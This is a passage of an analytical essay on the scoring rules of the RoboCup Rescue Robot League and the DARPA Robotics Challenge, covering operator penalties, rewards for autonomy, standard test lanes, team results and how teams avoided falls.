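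This term could change the teams' ranking. Team E found more victims per run than Team A (6.3 against 5.4) but averaged only 5.0 points. It worked in the two easier arenas and earned fewer points for most of its victims, but it also averaged 1.6 operators and 0.6 resets. With one operator and no resets, the same finds would have earned about 9.1 points, more than Team B's second-highest average of 7.6. However, Team E may have needed the extra people to find those victims.

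The square makes more sense as an incentive than as a measurement, since a second operator doesn't make a search less than half as useful. Jacoff and colleagues say they wanted better operator interfaces and more autonomy, so that fewer people could control more robots.

The formula gave a fully autonomous robot four times the score of a teleoperated one for the same finds. In Padua, two teams brought fully autonomous robots, which navigated parts of the yellow arena but produced no maps showing victims. They scored badly because they had earned almost no points before the multiplier was applied.

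### Victims reserved for autonomous robots

By 2011 the organisers had dropped the divisor and allowed each team only one operator at a time. To encourage autonomy, the RoboCupRescue Robot League (2011) reserved some of the victims for robots that could reach or find them without help:

- **Yellow arena, four victims.** Only a fully autonomous robot could score here. It had to recognise more than one sign of life in the same place before calling the operator to check. If it reported a heating pad with no victim, the team lost a minute.
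- **Orange arena, four victims.** The robot had to manage stairs, steep ramps and confined spaces, with or without an operator driving it.
- **Red arena, four victims.** Here the floor was made of stepfields, which are blocks of wooden posts cut to different heights. Teleoperation was again allowed.
- **Radio drop-out zone, two victims.** The operator drove the robot to the start of a marked hallway, which it then had to get through by itself. A victim waited at the far end, and it counted a second time if the robot made its own way back.

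Each victim was worth up to 70 points, whether the robot was teleoperated or autonomous. A team that used only teleoperation could reach just eight of the 14 victims, while an autonomous robot that climbed badly could still score on four victims that were closed to teleoperated robots. This addressed the problem from Padua more directly than a larger multiplier would have.

Jacoff and colleagues suggested interfering with the radio link in 2003, because radio often fails at real disaster sites. They hoped the interference would lead teams to develop autonomous behaviour or better ways of handling cables.

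The 2011 contest tested searching less than it seemed to, because operators knew where the victims were before each run. The organisers moved the victims between rounds so that a winning robot had to cover the whole arena. For a teleoperated robot, the number of victims therefore measured whether it could reach a known place and use its sensors there.

Judging the maps also became less subjective. In 2003 a judge graded each map on a three-step scale. In 2011 the organisers put half a barrel on each side of some walls. On an accurate map the two halves form a circle. If the robot loses track of its position while driving round to the other side, the halves don't line up, and the gap between them shows the size of the error.

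The RoboCup Rescue Robot League's *RoboCupRescue Rules 2026D* (2026) go further and compare a 3D map with a reference scan of the maze. The score is the share of the maze that the map covers, multiplied by 1/(1 + *e*), where *e* is the average error in metres. A map that covers 80% of the maze with an average error of 25 cm gets 0.64, before a bonus for colour or heat data. (The league still describes this formula as subject to discussion.)

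### Best-in-class awards

An overall total can hide what a robot is good at, so the league also gives best-in-class awards for single abilities. In 2011 these covered autonomy, mobility, manipulation and small drones. For the ground robot awards, half the score came from the ordinary runs and half from a special run. In the special run for mobility, robots earned points for going up and down stairs, a ramp and a pipe step and for driving figures of eight on the stepfields; victims didn't count. The special run for autonomy was a mapping task, and mapping has since gained its own award.

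These awards make it easier to diagnose a robot's weaknesses, much as DARPA's three qualifying areas did in 2007. They also show how much the overall ranking depends on one ability. According to ASTM International's *Project Report on RoboCupRescue, Nagoya, Japan* (2017), the overall winners typically come first in at least one category and often in two or three.

### From a maze to single-skill lanes

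At first the organisers arranged the posts in the stepfields at random. This made the terrain very difficult for robots and operators, as intended, but the results did not repeat well over many trials. The organisers then switched to symmetrical patterns, which are about equally hard from either end and are easy to describe and build. Random posts are probably more like real rubble, but two laboratories that each build a random field have different tests, so neither can tell whether a better result came from a better robot or an easier field.

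The rest of the arena changed in the same direction. At the 2017 championship in Nagoya, the organisers used more than 35 test methods, some separately and some combined into sequences and searches in a 400-square-metre maze. By 2025 the course had ten parts, each built around one difficulty: ramps, stepfields, diagonal rails, gravel, pallets, stairs, doors, a narrow passage, a raised path with holes and a small maze for mapping.

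Most of these are simple enough for anyone with a saw to build. *Arena Fabrication Guide for Salvador, Brazil (2025)* (Jacoff and Virts, 2025) gives dimensions, cutting lists and screw types. When the pandemic prevented an international event in 2021, the league planned to have teams run tests at home and score one another's videos, which would have been impossible with a single large maze.

The lanes test searching even less than the 2011 arenas did. A crate with a heat source, a moving target and other signs represents the victim, and in 2026 it may be anywhere in the lane. Only the maze still requires robots to explore and locate objects.

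### Two lanes and how they are scored

A standard terrain lane is 4.8 metres long and 2.4 metres wide, with low wooden walls. It has a square room in the middle and a hallway at each end. For the later rounds, organisers can tilt the floor of the room by 15 degrees.

In the K-rails lane, wooden rails lie diagonally across the floor. They start at 10 cm high, and organisers can raise them in 5 cm layers. Because of the angle, one side of a robot driving straight climbs before the other, which tends to turn it off course. In the hardest version, obstacles also narrow the path, so the robot has to steer precisely between the rails.

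The pallets-and-pipes lane has steps of about 15 or 30 cm made from stacked shipping pallets, with loose plastic pipes along the edges. The pipes roll under a robot's tracks, which keeps it from hooking them over the sharp edge of a pallet and pulling itself up. Jacoff and Virts say this forces tracked and wheeled robots to change shape using flippers, which are short extra tracks that swing up and down on a hinge. Legged robots have to climb or jump.

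The scoring is the same in both lanes. Under the RoboCupRescue Robot League's *RoboCupRescue Rules 2025F* (2025), a run in the first round goes as follows:

1. The operator sits where the robot is out of sight. Nobody may talk to the operator except to arrange a reset.
2. For ten minutes, the robot drives from one end of the lane to the other, up to ten times. Each traverse earns 1 point if the operator drives and 10 if the robot drives itself.
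3. For the next ten minutes, the robot works on objects mounted along the lane. Reading a target on a straight rail earns 1 point, and touching the inside of a hole there earns 2. Targets that face in several directions are worth twice as much. Turning a valve earns 10 points, but only in the final.
4. If the robot gets stuck, the team can carry it back to the previous end of the lane, which costs at least two minutes.

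The penalty for a reset is now much smaller than it used to be. In 2003 a reset reduced a single-operator team's score by more than half, and in 2011 the team lost the points it had collected in that run. The present rule makes more sense in a lane, where the aim is to count how often the robot succeeds.

The reward for autonomy, on the other hand, has grown quickly. In the notes of the RoboCupRescue Robot League's *2025-02-21 Team Leader Meeting* (2025), an autonomous traverse was going to earn 6 points. The rules for that year set it at 10, and the 2026 rules raised it again:

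| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Traverse driven by the operator | 1 point | 1 point |
| Autonomous traverse | 10 points | 15 points |
| Operator drives to the object, robot moves its arm autonomously | × 4 | × 10 |
| Robot does both autonomously | × 8 | × 20 |

Before bonuses, one autonomous traverse in 2025 was worth as much as ten perfect traverses by an operator. In 2026 it is worth more than a perfect teleoperated run. An attempt also carries little risk, because the operator can take over partway and still earn 1 point. If the robot succeeds autonomously with probability *p*, an attempt is worth on average 15*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 14*p* points. This is more than 1 whenever *p* is above 0, so a team should try autonomy even if it rarely works, unless the attempts take too much time or end in resets.

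This is a strong incentive, but it makes the score a poor guide to reliability. A robot that crosses by itself once and needs its operator for the other nine traverses gets 24 points, while one that an operator drives perfectly ten times gets 10. A fire brigade might well prefer the second robot. The league partly corrects for this in its 2026 award for autonomous mobility, which requires at least six successful autonomous traverses. It also advises that ten or more successes only "begin to indicate a reliable capability" (RoboCup Rescue Robot League's *League Overview*).

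"Autonomous" also has a narrower meaning here than in DARPA's races. The operator may set waypoints while the robot stands at either end of the lane, so the robot has to act on its own only between the ends. In 2026 teams may also map the lanes in advance, even for the final. Some of the robot's knowledge of the course can then be prepared before the run, as with Carnegie Mellon's edited route in 2005. The exception is the maze, where the league bans advance mapping and can rearrange the walls.

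Finally, the league divides each team's points in a lane by the best score in that lane, so that an easy lane doesn't count for more than a hard one. A team's total therefore depends on which other teams compete. Suppose a team makes ten teleoperated traverses over the K-rails in 2026. If nobody does better, it gets 100% for mobility in that lane. If another team makes all ten autonomously and earns 150 points, the same performance gets 6.7%. The league says that its tests make results comparable wherever and whenever they take place, which is true of the number of traverses at a given difficulty setting but not of the totals that decide the championship.

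### From contest task to standard and back

Many of the lanes are also official standards published by ASTM International, which has a committee for emergency-response robots. Fire brigades and bomb squads can use the tests to compare robots before buying them or to train operators. NIST develops these tests partly at RoboCup Rescue, and its *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* says the process "relies heavily on robot competitions" to refine the apparatus.

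The process starts with workshops where emergency responders describe what they need. NIST turns those needs into simple tasks, builds a prototype apparatus and tests it at contests and responders' training grounds. If it works, NIST submits the test to the ASTM committee, and later contests use the resulting standard as a task. NIST's *Performance of Emergency Response Robots* lists published standards for symmetrical stepfields, ramps, gravel, stairs and K-rails, among others. NIST has developed more than 50 tests and standardised more than 20 of them. The 2023 championship used 20 of its ground-robot tests.

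Contests are useful for developing test methods because they produce a lot of data from very different machines. NIST says that its events typically yield more than a hundred trials in under a week. Jacoff, Sheh and colleagues point out in *Using competitions to advance the development of standard test methods* (2012) that contests also expose the tests to highly experimental robots. This matters because a test that works only for today's commercial models would soon be out of date. The process can also find faults in the tests, as when repeated trials led the organisers to give up the random version of the stepfields.

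The standards leave buyers to decide how good a robot has to be. A bomb squad can require a set number of traverses over rails of a certain height, while another buyer can ask for less. This is sensible because NIST can then measure climbing without deciding how much each job requires.

The same people run much of this system, however. Adam Jacoff of NIST helped design the arenas, chaired the contest from 2001 and also chairs the ASTM committee. That has surely made it easier to carry lessons from one to the other, but most of the published evidence that the tests are good comes from people who built them. One piece of outside evidence comes from a transit police bomb squad in Washington, D.C., which trained at NIST with two robots it had just bought, of a model that had won an award at the 2006 championship. The purchase shows that a real user wanted a robot that had done well in the arena,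 but not how well the robot worked on the job.

### What teams built

A team from Brno University of Technology, which won in Padua in 2003, put much of its effort into the operator's interface. Its four-wheeled robot carried cameras that turned with the operator's head, and the operator saw the picture through goggles. Jacoff and colleagues credit this display with helping the operator steer through narrow passages with very few penalties. The display suited the scoring formula, under which extra operators and collisions lowered a team's score.

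At the AAAI contest the same year, the winning team, from a US national laboratory in Idaho, let its operator switch at any moment between direct control and various degrees of autonomy. This reduced the operator's workload and helped in tight spaces. Jacoff and colleagues describe what these teams built but don't quote any team saying it built something because of the scoring rule.

Automatic mapping was rarer. International University Bremen was the only team in Padua whose robots made maps by themselves, using a laser-like range finder. The organisers had meant the scoring to strongly encourage this, but the points weren't enough to put the team in the top three. It received a technical award instead.

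For flippers, too, the evidence is mostly about what the organisers wanted. They designed the pipe steps to encourage robots that change shape. The current rules mention flippers as a normal part of a robot and even allow teams to turn valves with them, so flippers are evidently common in the league. But teams may not have adopted them because of the pipes, since flippers also help on ordinary stairs.

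The link between the rules and how teams responded is clearer for degraded communications. Since 2022, teams have been able to earn bonus points by letting a device slow down their radio link and drop some of the data. In 2026 the worst setting was a bandwidth of 5 megabits per second, 10% data loss and a delay of a tenth of a second. ComNets (2026), the research group at TU Dortmund University that developed the device, reports that 11 of the 23 teams accepted the challenge that year, including the top three in the final. The champions, from FH Wels in Austria, had built their own copy of the device from published instructions and used it to tune their robot at home. ComNets has an interest in the device's success, but the team would have had little reason to build a copy except to prepare for this part of the contest.

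### Do known lanes invite specialised machines?

Anderson and colleagues complained that detailed rules in robot soccer lead to special-purpose machinery. The objection seems even more serious for lanes that come with a cutting list, because a team can build the rails at home and adjust its robot until it handles them well, without making it any better on real rubble. Practising on one pattern of rails may not help anywhere else, unlike practising with a poor radio link, which will probably help wherever the radio is poor.

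The organisers have never tried to exclude specialists. In 2003 they let teams start some runs at the harder arenas so that purpose-built robots could show what they could do. In 2011 best-in-class winners could teach their methods to other teams at a training camp, so a robot that only climbed well could still be useful if others copied how it climbed.

To win the championship, though, a robot needs a range of abilities. Teams can change a robot's configuration between runs but not its means of locomotion, so they can't use wheels for one lane and legs for another. In 2026, a team must also score in a lane during the first round before it may enter that lane in the semi-finals or final. The league says it introduced this rule to get every team to attempt every lane. Teams can also earn extra points from bars that lean into the path. Large robots have an advantage on high steps, but the bars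 make them steer carefully and crouch.

The difficulty also changes. Jacoff told HSToday that one year's contest used the same tests as before but made the settings harder towards the end. A robot tuned to 10 cm rails on a flat floor may fail when the rails are higher and the floor slopes.

These are reasonable answers, and they make it unlikely that a machine built for one obstacle could win. But teams know what all ten parts of the course are, so they can still prepare for them. A high total is good evidence that a robot can handle many known obstacles, and weaker evidence that it could handle an unfamiliar one. Testing the best robots in a building that no team had seen would help show whether they could.

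The league has also begun to deal with differences between robots' bodies. In 2026 it introduced separate certificates for tracked, wheeled, two-legged and four-legged robots, because teams were concerned about whether it was fair to compare such different machines. It is also developing a contest in which every team uses the same robot. The 2025 plan was to use the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot with wheels, so that teams could concentrate on software and share their code. Any difference in score would then come from the software, the operator or luck.

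## The DARPA Robotics Challenge, 2013 to 2015

DARPA had already run a contest in which several teams used the same model of robot. In its Robotics Challenge, seven teams used Atlas, a humanoid made by Boston Dynamics, and DARPA supplied most of these machines. Other teams brought their own robots. All the robots had to do tasks a person might do in a damaged power station, such as opening a door, turning a valve and cutting through a wall.

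DARPA created the challenge in response to the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, when radiation kept emergency workers out of the plant. It wanted robots that could move through damaged buildings, use tools made for people, make some decisions by themselves, and take orders from operators with little or no training in robotics. The contest tested the first two abilities much better than the last two.

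### Three stages side by side

The first stage took place in a simulator so that teams without a robot could enter, and the best of them won an Atlas robot. The later stages, the Trials and the Finals, used real robots.

| | Simulated round, June 2013 | Trials, December 2013 | Finals, June 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 3, with five runs at each | 8 separate tasks, one attempt at each | 8 in one run, with one run on each of two days |
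| Time limit | 30 minutes per run in the draft rules | 30 minutes per task | 1 hour for everything |
| Points | Up to 4 per run, 60 in all | Up to 4 per task, 32 in all | 1 per task, 8 in all; the faster team won a tie |
| Link to the operator | Half a second of delay; 60 to 900 megabits per run | Switched between 1 megabit per second with 0.1 s delay and 100 kilobits per second with 1 s delay | A slow link that was always on, and a faster one that was not |
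| After a fall | The simulated robot could get up and go on | A safety tether caught the robot; help from people cost the bonus point | No tether; a reset cost ten minutes |

The figures for the simulated round come mainly from Robohub's *DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge results* (2013). The figures for the Trials come from *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)* (2017), the final report of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) team, which won the simulated round and came second in the other two.

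### Counting bits in the simulated round

In the simulator, Atlas had to get into a small utility vehicle, drive it and get out; walk over mud, hills and rubble; and screw a hose onto a spigot and open a valve. A draft of DARPA's *Virtual Robotics Challenge Rules* (2012) ranked teams by how much of the tasks they completed, then by how little data passed between the robot and its operator, and then by time. It justified the second criterion as a surrogate for autonomy. Presumably the idea was that an operator needs far less data to pick a destination than to steer every joint.

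For the event, DARPA awarded points and gave each run a fixed data budget. The smallest budget, 60 megabits, averages about 33 kilobits per second over half an hour. The limit on what the operator could send was sometimes far lower. IHMC mentions a minimum of 64 bits per second, enough for about one command per second to place a hand or foot.

At that rate, even the method of counting mattered. Internet protocols add addressing information to each message, and for one tiny message a second this overhead would have been almost a hundred times the size of the message. Resent packets would also have counted against teams with poor connections. After discussions with IHMC, DARPA agreed to count only the contents of the messages, and IHMC wrote an example program to show how.

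IHMC's main answer to the data limits was compression:

- The software rounded joint angles to 10 bits each.
- The robot's laser scanner measured its surroundings continuously, but the software sent a measurement only if it changed the map the operator already had.
- The operator chose how often to receive a camera image and at what quality. One small image a second at the lowest quality took 10 kilobits per second.

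The team had also written software that could drive the car by itself. It ran out of time to integrate the software, and flaws in the simulator's physics got in the way, so an operator drove with the arrow keys. The contest treated data volume as a proxy for autonomy, yet its winner used plain teleoperation for one of the three tasks. The data limit did rule out the crudest forms of remote control. In the walking task, for example, the operator chose the path and adjusted single footsteps while the software kept the robot balanced. But a team could save data by compressing it as well as by making the robot more independent, so low data use did not necessarily mean more autonomy.

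In other respects, this stage was the best-designed measurement of the three. Each team made 15 runs, and all teams faced the same five versions of each task. The draft of DARPA's *Virtual Robotics Challenge Technical Guide* (2012) called for varying the ground friction and for moving objects between runs so that teams could not tune their software to one layout. The draft rules also banned teams from revealing the settings until DARPA had announced the results.

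Over repeated runs, IHMC was more reliable at walking and the hose task than at driving. It scored all 20 points for walking, 19 for the hose and 13 for driving, a total of 52 out of 60. It got one point in each of its first two driving runs and full marks in the last two, so a single run could have made its driving look either very poor or perfect.

The weakness was the simulator, which handled contact between a seated robot and the car badly. IHMC therefore had Atlas hover just above the seat, supporting itself with its left hand and left foot. This was overfitting to the course, since the problem it solved existed only in the software. The simulator also made falls much less serious than they are in reality. In one walking run, the simulated Atlas fell on the hills, got up and still earned all four points, whereas no two-legged robot that fell at the Finals two years later got up again.

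### The Trials and the tasks a team could skip

Sixteen teams took part in the Trials at a speedway in Homestead, Florida. The eight tasks were driving, crossing rough terrain, climbing a ladder, clearing debris, going through three doors, cutting a hole in a wall, closing valves and attaching a fire hose. In each task, a team could earn three points for partial progress and a fourth for finishing without anyone touching the robot.

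SCHAFT, a Tokyo company, won the Trials with 27 points, ahead of IHMC with 20 and Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue with 18. Gill Pratt, who ran the programme for DARPA, had said he would be thrilled if even one team scored half the available points, and four did. SCHAFT, by then owned by Google, withdrew before the Finals to work on its first commercial product.

Because the tasks were separate, teams could specialise. IHMC decided at the start not to prepare for driving, which would have taken too much time, and it never practised the ladder. Its engineers expected full marks for the wall, doors, valves and terrain, two points for the hose and one for the debris, for a total of 19. The robot fell at the valves but did better than expected with the hose, and the team scored 20. For this team, at least, practice in a replica of the course was a good guide to the total. But the score also depended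 on how the team chose to use a few months of work, and a team that prepared for all eight tasks might have scored less with equally good software.

Small features of a robot's body also affected its score. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues point out that robots whose knees could bend backwards did very well on the ladder, while Atlas, whose knees could not, had a lot of trouble. A high ladder score was probably better evidence of suitable knees than of good climbing software.

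### What changed for the Finals

After the Trials, Pratt wanted robots that fell less often, withstood falls, ran on batteries and wireless links, and did more by themselves. According to Robohub's *DARPA announces new challenges, teams and research goals for the DRC's finale*, he changed the rules to make teams rely less on remote control of single joints. In June 2014, DARPA announced that the robots would have one hour instead of four to do all the tasks, with worse communications and no tethers. A robot that fell would have to get up by itself.

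DARPA later relaxed the last rule and allowed resets. A reset took ten minutes of the available hour, but the robot could then continue. Atkeson and colleagues, whose own robot never needed a reset, argue that robots are useless for disaster recovery if people have to rescue them, which is hard to dispute where the danger is radiation. But allowing resets made sense for measuring what the robots could do. IHMC's robot fell on the rough terrain on the first day. Without a reset, its run would have ended there, and nobody would have learned that it could walk back through the door, cross the same terrain and reach the stairs. DARPA's 2004 desert race had already shown that a contest reveals little when every run ends at the first serious failure.

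The course began with driving and getting out of the vehicle. The robot then had to open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall, do a surprise task, get past rubble and climb stairs. As Popular Science's *For Autonomous Robots, The School of Hard Knocks Is In Session* reports, each task was worth one point. Robohub's *DARPA's Robotics Challenge* adds that time decided between teams with equal points. Here are the top seven of the 23 teams, by their better day:

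| Team | Robot | Points | Time (min:s) | Rubble task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST | Legs, with wheels for rolling on its knees | 8 | 44:28 | Debris |
| IHMC | Atlas | 8 | 50:26 | Rough terrain |
| Tartan Rescue | CHIMP, with tracks on its limbs | 8 | 55:15 | Debris |
| NimbRo Rescue | Legs and wheels | 7 | 34:00 | Debris |
| RoboSimian | Limbs and wheels | 7 | 47:59 | Debris |
| MIT | Atlas | 7 | 50:25 | Rough terrain |
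| WPI-CMU | Atlas | 7 | 56:06 | Rough terrain |

Three teams completed every task, so speed alone decided which of them won the $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 prizes. Points did more to distinguish the other teams. The median score among all 23 teams was 4, and four teams scored zero.

Completing all eight tasks in one run is much harder than completing any one of them. IHMC says it succeeded in more than four out of five practice attempts at every task. A robot with an 80% chance at each task, independent of the others, would average 6.4 points but complete all eight only 17% of the time (0.8<sup>8</sup>). At 90% per task, the chance of a perfect run rises to 43%. A perfect score therefore required either very reliable behaviour or some luck, and one or two runs are too few to show which.

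### Why robots with wheels never crossed the rough terrain

The rubble task let a robot either cross a field of tilted cinder blocks or get through a patch of light debris on a flat floor. Robots with wheels or tracks took the debris route, and CHIMP ploughed through it. All the two-legged robots that reached the task took the cinder block route, because shuffling through debris tended to jam their feet and picking it up took too long.

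Atkeson and colleagues were surprised by this, since engineers had originally promoted tracked and four-legged designs as better than two legs on rough ground. NimbRo Rescue and RoboSimian also avoided the stairs, but both scored seven points by completing every other task. NimbRo's robot was more than ten minutes faster than the winner, but under the scoring rule speed could not make up for the missing point.

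DRC-Hubo, the robot from KAIST in South Korea, combined legs with wheels. It could stand up to climb stairs or use tools, and kneel to roll across a floor, which made it much less likely to fall. Four of the top five robots had wheels or tracks. This is good evidence that such hybrids suit a building with flat floors and a little debris, but little evidence of how they would perform in a collapsed building, because the course let these robots avoid the part that most resembled one.

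It is unclear whether teams added wheels because of this choice. Wheels would have helped on the flat parts of the course anyway, and Atkeson and colleagues describe the pattern without quoting any team that gave this reason. They also note that larger feet make a robot harder to tip over. The practical limit on foot size was the size of a cinder block, but no team built feet that large.

KAIST, which won the Finals, and SCHAFT, which won the Trials, both worked hard to keep their motors cool. Atlas's forearm motors sometimes overheated and shut down. The scoring rule gave no points for cooling, but a motor that overheated during an hour-long run could make the robot fail a task.

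### Familiar tasks and a longer drill bit

Teams knew most of the course in advance, including the vehicle model and the types of valve and door handle. Atkeson and colleagues say that most teams therefore did not program their robots to cope with much variation. The software usually had a single plan for each task, with adjustable numbers for the object's position and size. CHIMP was an exception, with a richer collection of plans.

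Such plans broke easily. Even KAIST, the eventual winner, had problems because the drill bit at the Finals was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. The robot from AIST-NEDO, a Japanese team, had a 4 cm error in its estimate of the ground level and fell as it stepped off the terrain. WPI-CMU, a joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, had to change settings that had long worked reliably on its own copy of the course. The team suspects the cause was running the robot on battery power for the first time.

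DARPA meant the surprise task to test something teams had rehearsed less. But teams knew roughly what kind of task to expect, and WPI-CMU's operators handled it mostly by direct teleoperation. Teams also had little reason to invest in general skills, because the surprise task was worth only one of the eight points.

The vehicle shows how far preparation could go. DARPA wanted robots that could use equipment made for people, but Atlas was too big for the driver's seat and could not reach the ground when getting out. The Atlas teams had it drive from the passenger seat, with modifications:

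- IHMC clamped a handle to the steering wheel with a spring in between, and built a second accelerator that worked the real one through a hydraulic line.
- It stuck a checkerboard pattern on the bonnet so that the robot's software could work out where it was sitting.
- WPI-CMU used wooden blocks to hold the robot in the same position each time, a wooden bar for it to lean on and an extension for the accelerator.
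- Both teams added a step so that the robot could climb down.

These were sensible solutions, and rescuers could perhaps prepare a vehicle in the same way before sending a robot into a dangerous area. But the points for driving and getting out show only that Atlas could use this vehicle after people had adapted it, not that it could use whatever vehicle was available.

### What the Atlas teams' scores say

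The seven teams with an Atlas scored 8, 7, 7, 5, 3, 2 and 0 at the Finals, nearly the whole range. So the choice of robot cannot explain most of the differences between them. Six of these teams have published scores for every stage:

| Team | Simulated round (of 60) | Trials (of 32) | Finals (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHMC | 52 | 20 | 8 |
| WPI, later WPI-CMU | 39 | 11 | 7 |
| MIT | 34 | 16 | 7 |
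| TRACLabs | 30 | 11 | 5 |
| ViGIR | 27 | 8 | 3 |
| Trooper | 24 | 9 | 2 |

The teams finished the Finals in almost the same order as in the simulator two years earlier. Only MIT and WPI-CMU, which were tied on points, changed places. Simulated robots have no worn joints or faulty sensors, so the similar order suggests that good software and well-trained operators made a lasting difference. Funding may have added to that difference, however, because after the Trials DARPA offered up to $1 million each to most of these teams but only up to $500,000 to ViGIR.

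Even among teams using the same model of robot, a score could depend on which parts were working that day. WPI-CMU's Atlas ran for hours or at most days between failures, and only Boston Dynamics could repair it. Its two forearms rarely worked at the same time. The team had developed two-handed ways of using the drill, which were more reliable when both arms worked, and later called this a big mistake.

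### How much the operators did

Atkeson and colleagues investigated what went wrong at the Finals by asking teams to report on their own runs and comparing these reports with videos. All top six teams reported major operator errors that led to a fall, a failed task, a reset or a long delay. Operators were trying to finish quickly, and the researchers concluded that time pressure caused mistakes. They found no evidence that any robot fell because it was moving too fast.

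Teams volunteered these reports, so candid teams may look worse than secretive ones. The researchers belonged to WPI-CMU, which came seventh and had chosen to go slowly, so the conclusion suited them. But teams have little reason to invent embarrassing mistakes, and IHMC's report supports the finding. On the first day, its robot fell from the cinder blocks because the operators had not switched to the posture they normally used for long downward steps. It fell again on the stairs, and the team attributes that fall to hurrying, a programming bug and probably damage from the first fall.

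No robot was fully teleoperated, and none was fully autonomous even within a single task. Typically, the operator marked an object, such as a valve, in a camera image or 3D scan. Software then worked out the object's exact position and planned the movement, and the operator could correct the plan. When everything went well, the operator often did nothing else. If something went wrong, operators wanted to be able to take more direct control, down to moving a single joint.

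Autonomy probably doesn't explain much of the ranking, because teams used it in similar ways. Even the top teams depended on people to find objects and correct errors, though Japanese newspapers had blamed a lack of autonomy for their country's disappointing results.

The worse communications were supposed to change this. Operators had a fast connection only in some parts of the course or at some times, but they always had a slow link that carried roughly 9,600 bits per second. That was too slow for live video, and not quite fast enough even for the one small image per second that IHMC had used in the simulator. But with IHMC's compression, a command to move a hand took about 64 bits, so the slow link could have carried more than a hundred such commands per second. Operators could therefore always correct the robot, even if they could not see very well what it was doing.

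Atkeson and colleagues say that teams relied too much on their operators and on this link to make up for weak perception and autonomy software. They also give a reason unrelated to the rules, which is that many teams consisted mostly of hardware and control specialists, while self-driving car companies were hiring the students who knew about perception. A complete blackout at unpredictable times would have pushed teams harder to make their robots independent, but it could also have ended many runs early.

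Some blackouts were accidental. On the second day, WPI-CMU's robot stood in front of the stairs for at least six minutes because DARPA's connection had failed where it should have worked fully. The clock kept running, and without the delay the team would have finished in about 50 minutes, narrowly beating MIT for sixth place. CHIMP also seems to have lost its connection while driving that day, and it crashed the car. These failures on DARPA's side showed, as the planned degradation had not, that neither team had programmed its robot to do anything useful by itself when the link went dead. Atkeson and colleagues write that CHIMP could easily have stopped the car, and they admit that their own team should have prepared for this too.

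### Expert crews for a robot meant for beginners

Before the simulated round, Pratt said that there is usually no time for training in a disaster, so the people who know what needs to be done should be able to use the robot without its builders' help. But the contest let builders operate their own robots, and winning depended heavily on practice.

IHMC treated the simulated round partly as a sporting event. Anyone on the team could try out as an operator, but had to score full marks on a task repeatedly to qualify. Operators had to requalify after each software change. Each worked on only one run so they could concentrate on it. Before the Finals, the team practised several times a day for about two weeks.

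At the Finals, four people worked in IHMC's control room. One sent commands to the robot, a co-pilot read a checklist based on mistakes from earlier practice runs, and two others planned strategy, one of them in radio contact with the people beside the course. Under the 2003 RoboCup Rescue formula, the team might have lost most of its points for using a crew like this, but the number of operators did not affect a team's score under DARPA's rules.

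A trained crew is realistic for some uses, since a nuclear plant could employ one, but the scores give no evidence about DARPA's fourth aim, a robot that beginners can operate. Atkeson and colleagues write that only operators with months of practice could supervise these robots, and that even they made errors. DARPA could have tested the aim directly by having a firefighter operate the robot for part of each run.

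### Going slowly to avoid falls

WPI-CMU planned to use almost the whole hour. The team expected other Atlas teams to rush, make mistakes and damage their robots. *No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes how the team's robot took one 40 cm step every four seconds, although it could walk reliably at about four times that speed. At the slower pace, the robot could stop at any moment and the operators could think about what to do next.

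The team also wrote software to notice when the robot was about to push itself over. Research on balance had concentrated on pushes from outside, but these robots mostly fell because of their own actions, for example by pressing too hard against a wall. The software estimated a "corrected capture point", which is roughly the place on the ground where the robot has to be able to support itself in order to come to rest. In one direction, its position is

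*c* + *v*√(*z*/*g*) + Δ

where *c* is the position of the robot's centre of mass above the ground, *v* its horizontal speed, *z* its height and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The last term, Δ, corrects for outside forces and for errors in the robot's model of its own weight.

Suppose the centre of mass is 1 metre high and moves backwards at 10 cm per second. The speed shifts the point backwards by about 3 cm. If a wall also pushes the robot backwards at that height with a steady force equal to 5% of its weight, the point shifts another 5 cm. A warning based only on the centre of mass would miss both effects and usually came too late. While the robot stood and worked with its arms, the software checked whether the point was still within a safe area between and under its feet. If not, it froze the arms, kept the robot balancing and left the rest to the operator. (Predicting falls while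 the robot was walking was harder, because the point then moves about a lot anyway.)

On the first day, the robot's foot landed across two cinder blocks instead of on one. The operators noticed, stopped the robot and worked out how to continue. On the second day, the robot's right forearm broke just as it began to cut the wall. The arm wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards. The software froze the robot in time, and the operator brought it back into balance.

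WPI-CMU scored seven points on each day, 14 of a possible 16. It failed only the drill task, once because of a programming error and once because of the robot's broken arm. It was the only team to attempt every task on both days without a fall or a reset. Yet it came seventh, because the scoring rule gave no direct credit for avoiding falls and counted only each team's better day.

IHMC tried both approaches with the same robot. On the first day the team hurried, and the robot fell twice and scored seven points. On the second day the team decided to go "slow and steady", and the robot completed all eight tasks. It fell only afterwards, while performing a victory routine for the crowd. This supports WPI-CMU's argument, but IHMC had also fixed the bug in its stair-climbing program overnight and learned which posture the cinder blocks required, so going slowly was probably one of several reasons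 for the better run.

Cautious teams varied in speed. IHMC's careful run took 50 minutes, almost the same as MIT's best, so a cautious team didn't have to finish last. WPI-CMU's first run ended only about 30 seconds before the limit, and a single reset would have made it run out of time. Its strategy worked only because the team rarely needed a reset.

Fear of falling also limited how much some teams rehearsed. DARPA did not allow safety ropes at the rehearsal, and IHMC and WPI-CMU skipped most of the tasks there. WPI-CMU thought a fall would wreck its robot. Some other teams with two-legged robots had stopped using ropes early in development because they believed ropes made operators too cautious and slowed progress. The Finals cannot show which approach produces better robots, because these teams differed in many other ways.

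### Was the event a bust?

Most people who heard of the Finals saw the robots fall. *IEEE Spectrum* magazine's video of the falls had 1.4 million views within a month, and DARPA's own had 140,000. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* argued in its subtitle that DARPA needed to hold another contest, with even more pratfalls. Atkeson and colleagues cite the article as an example of commentators having expected more autonomy.

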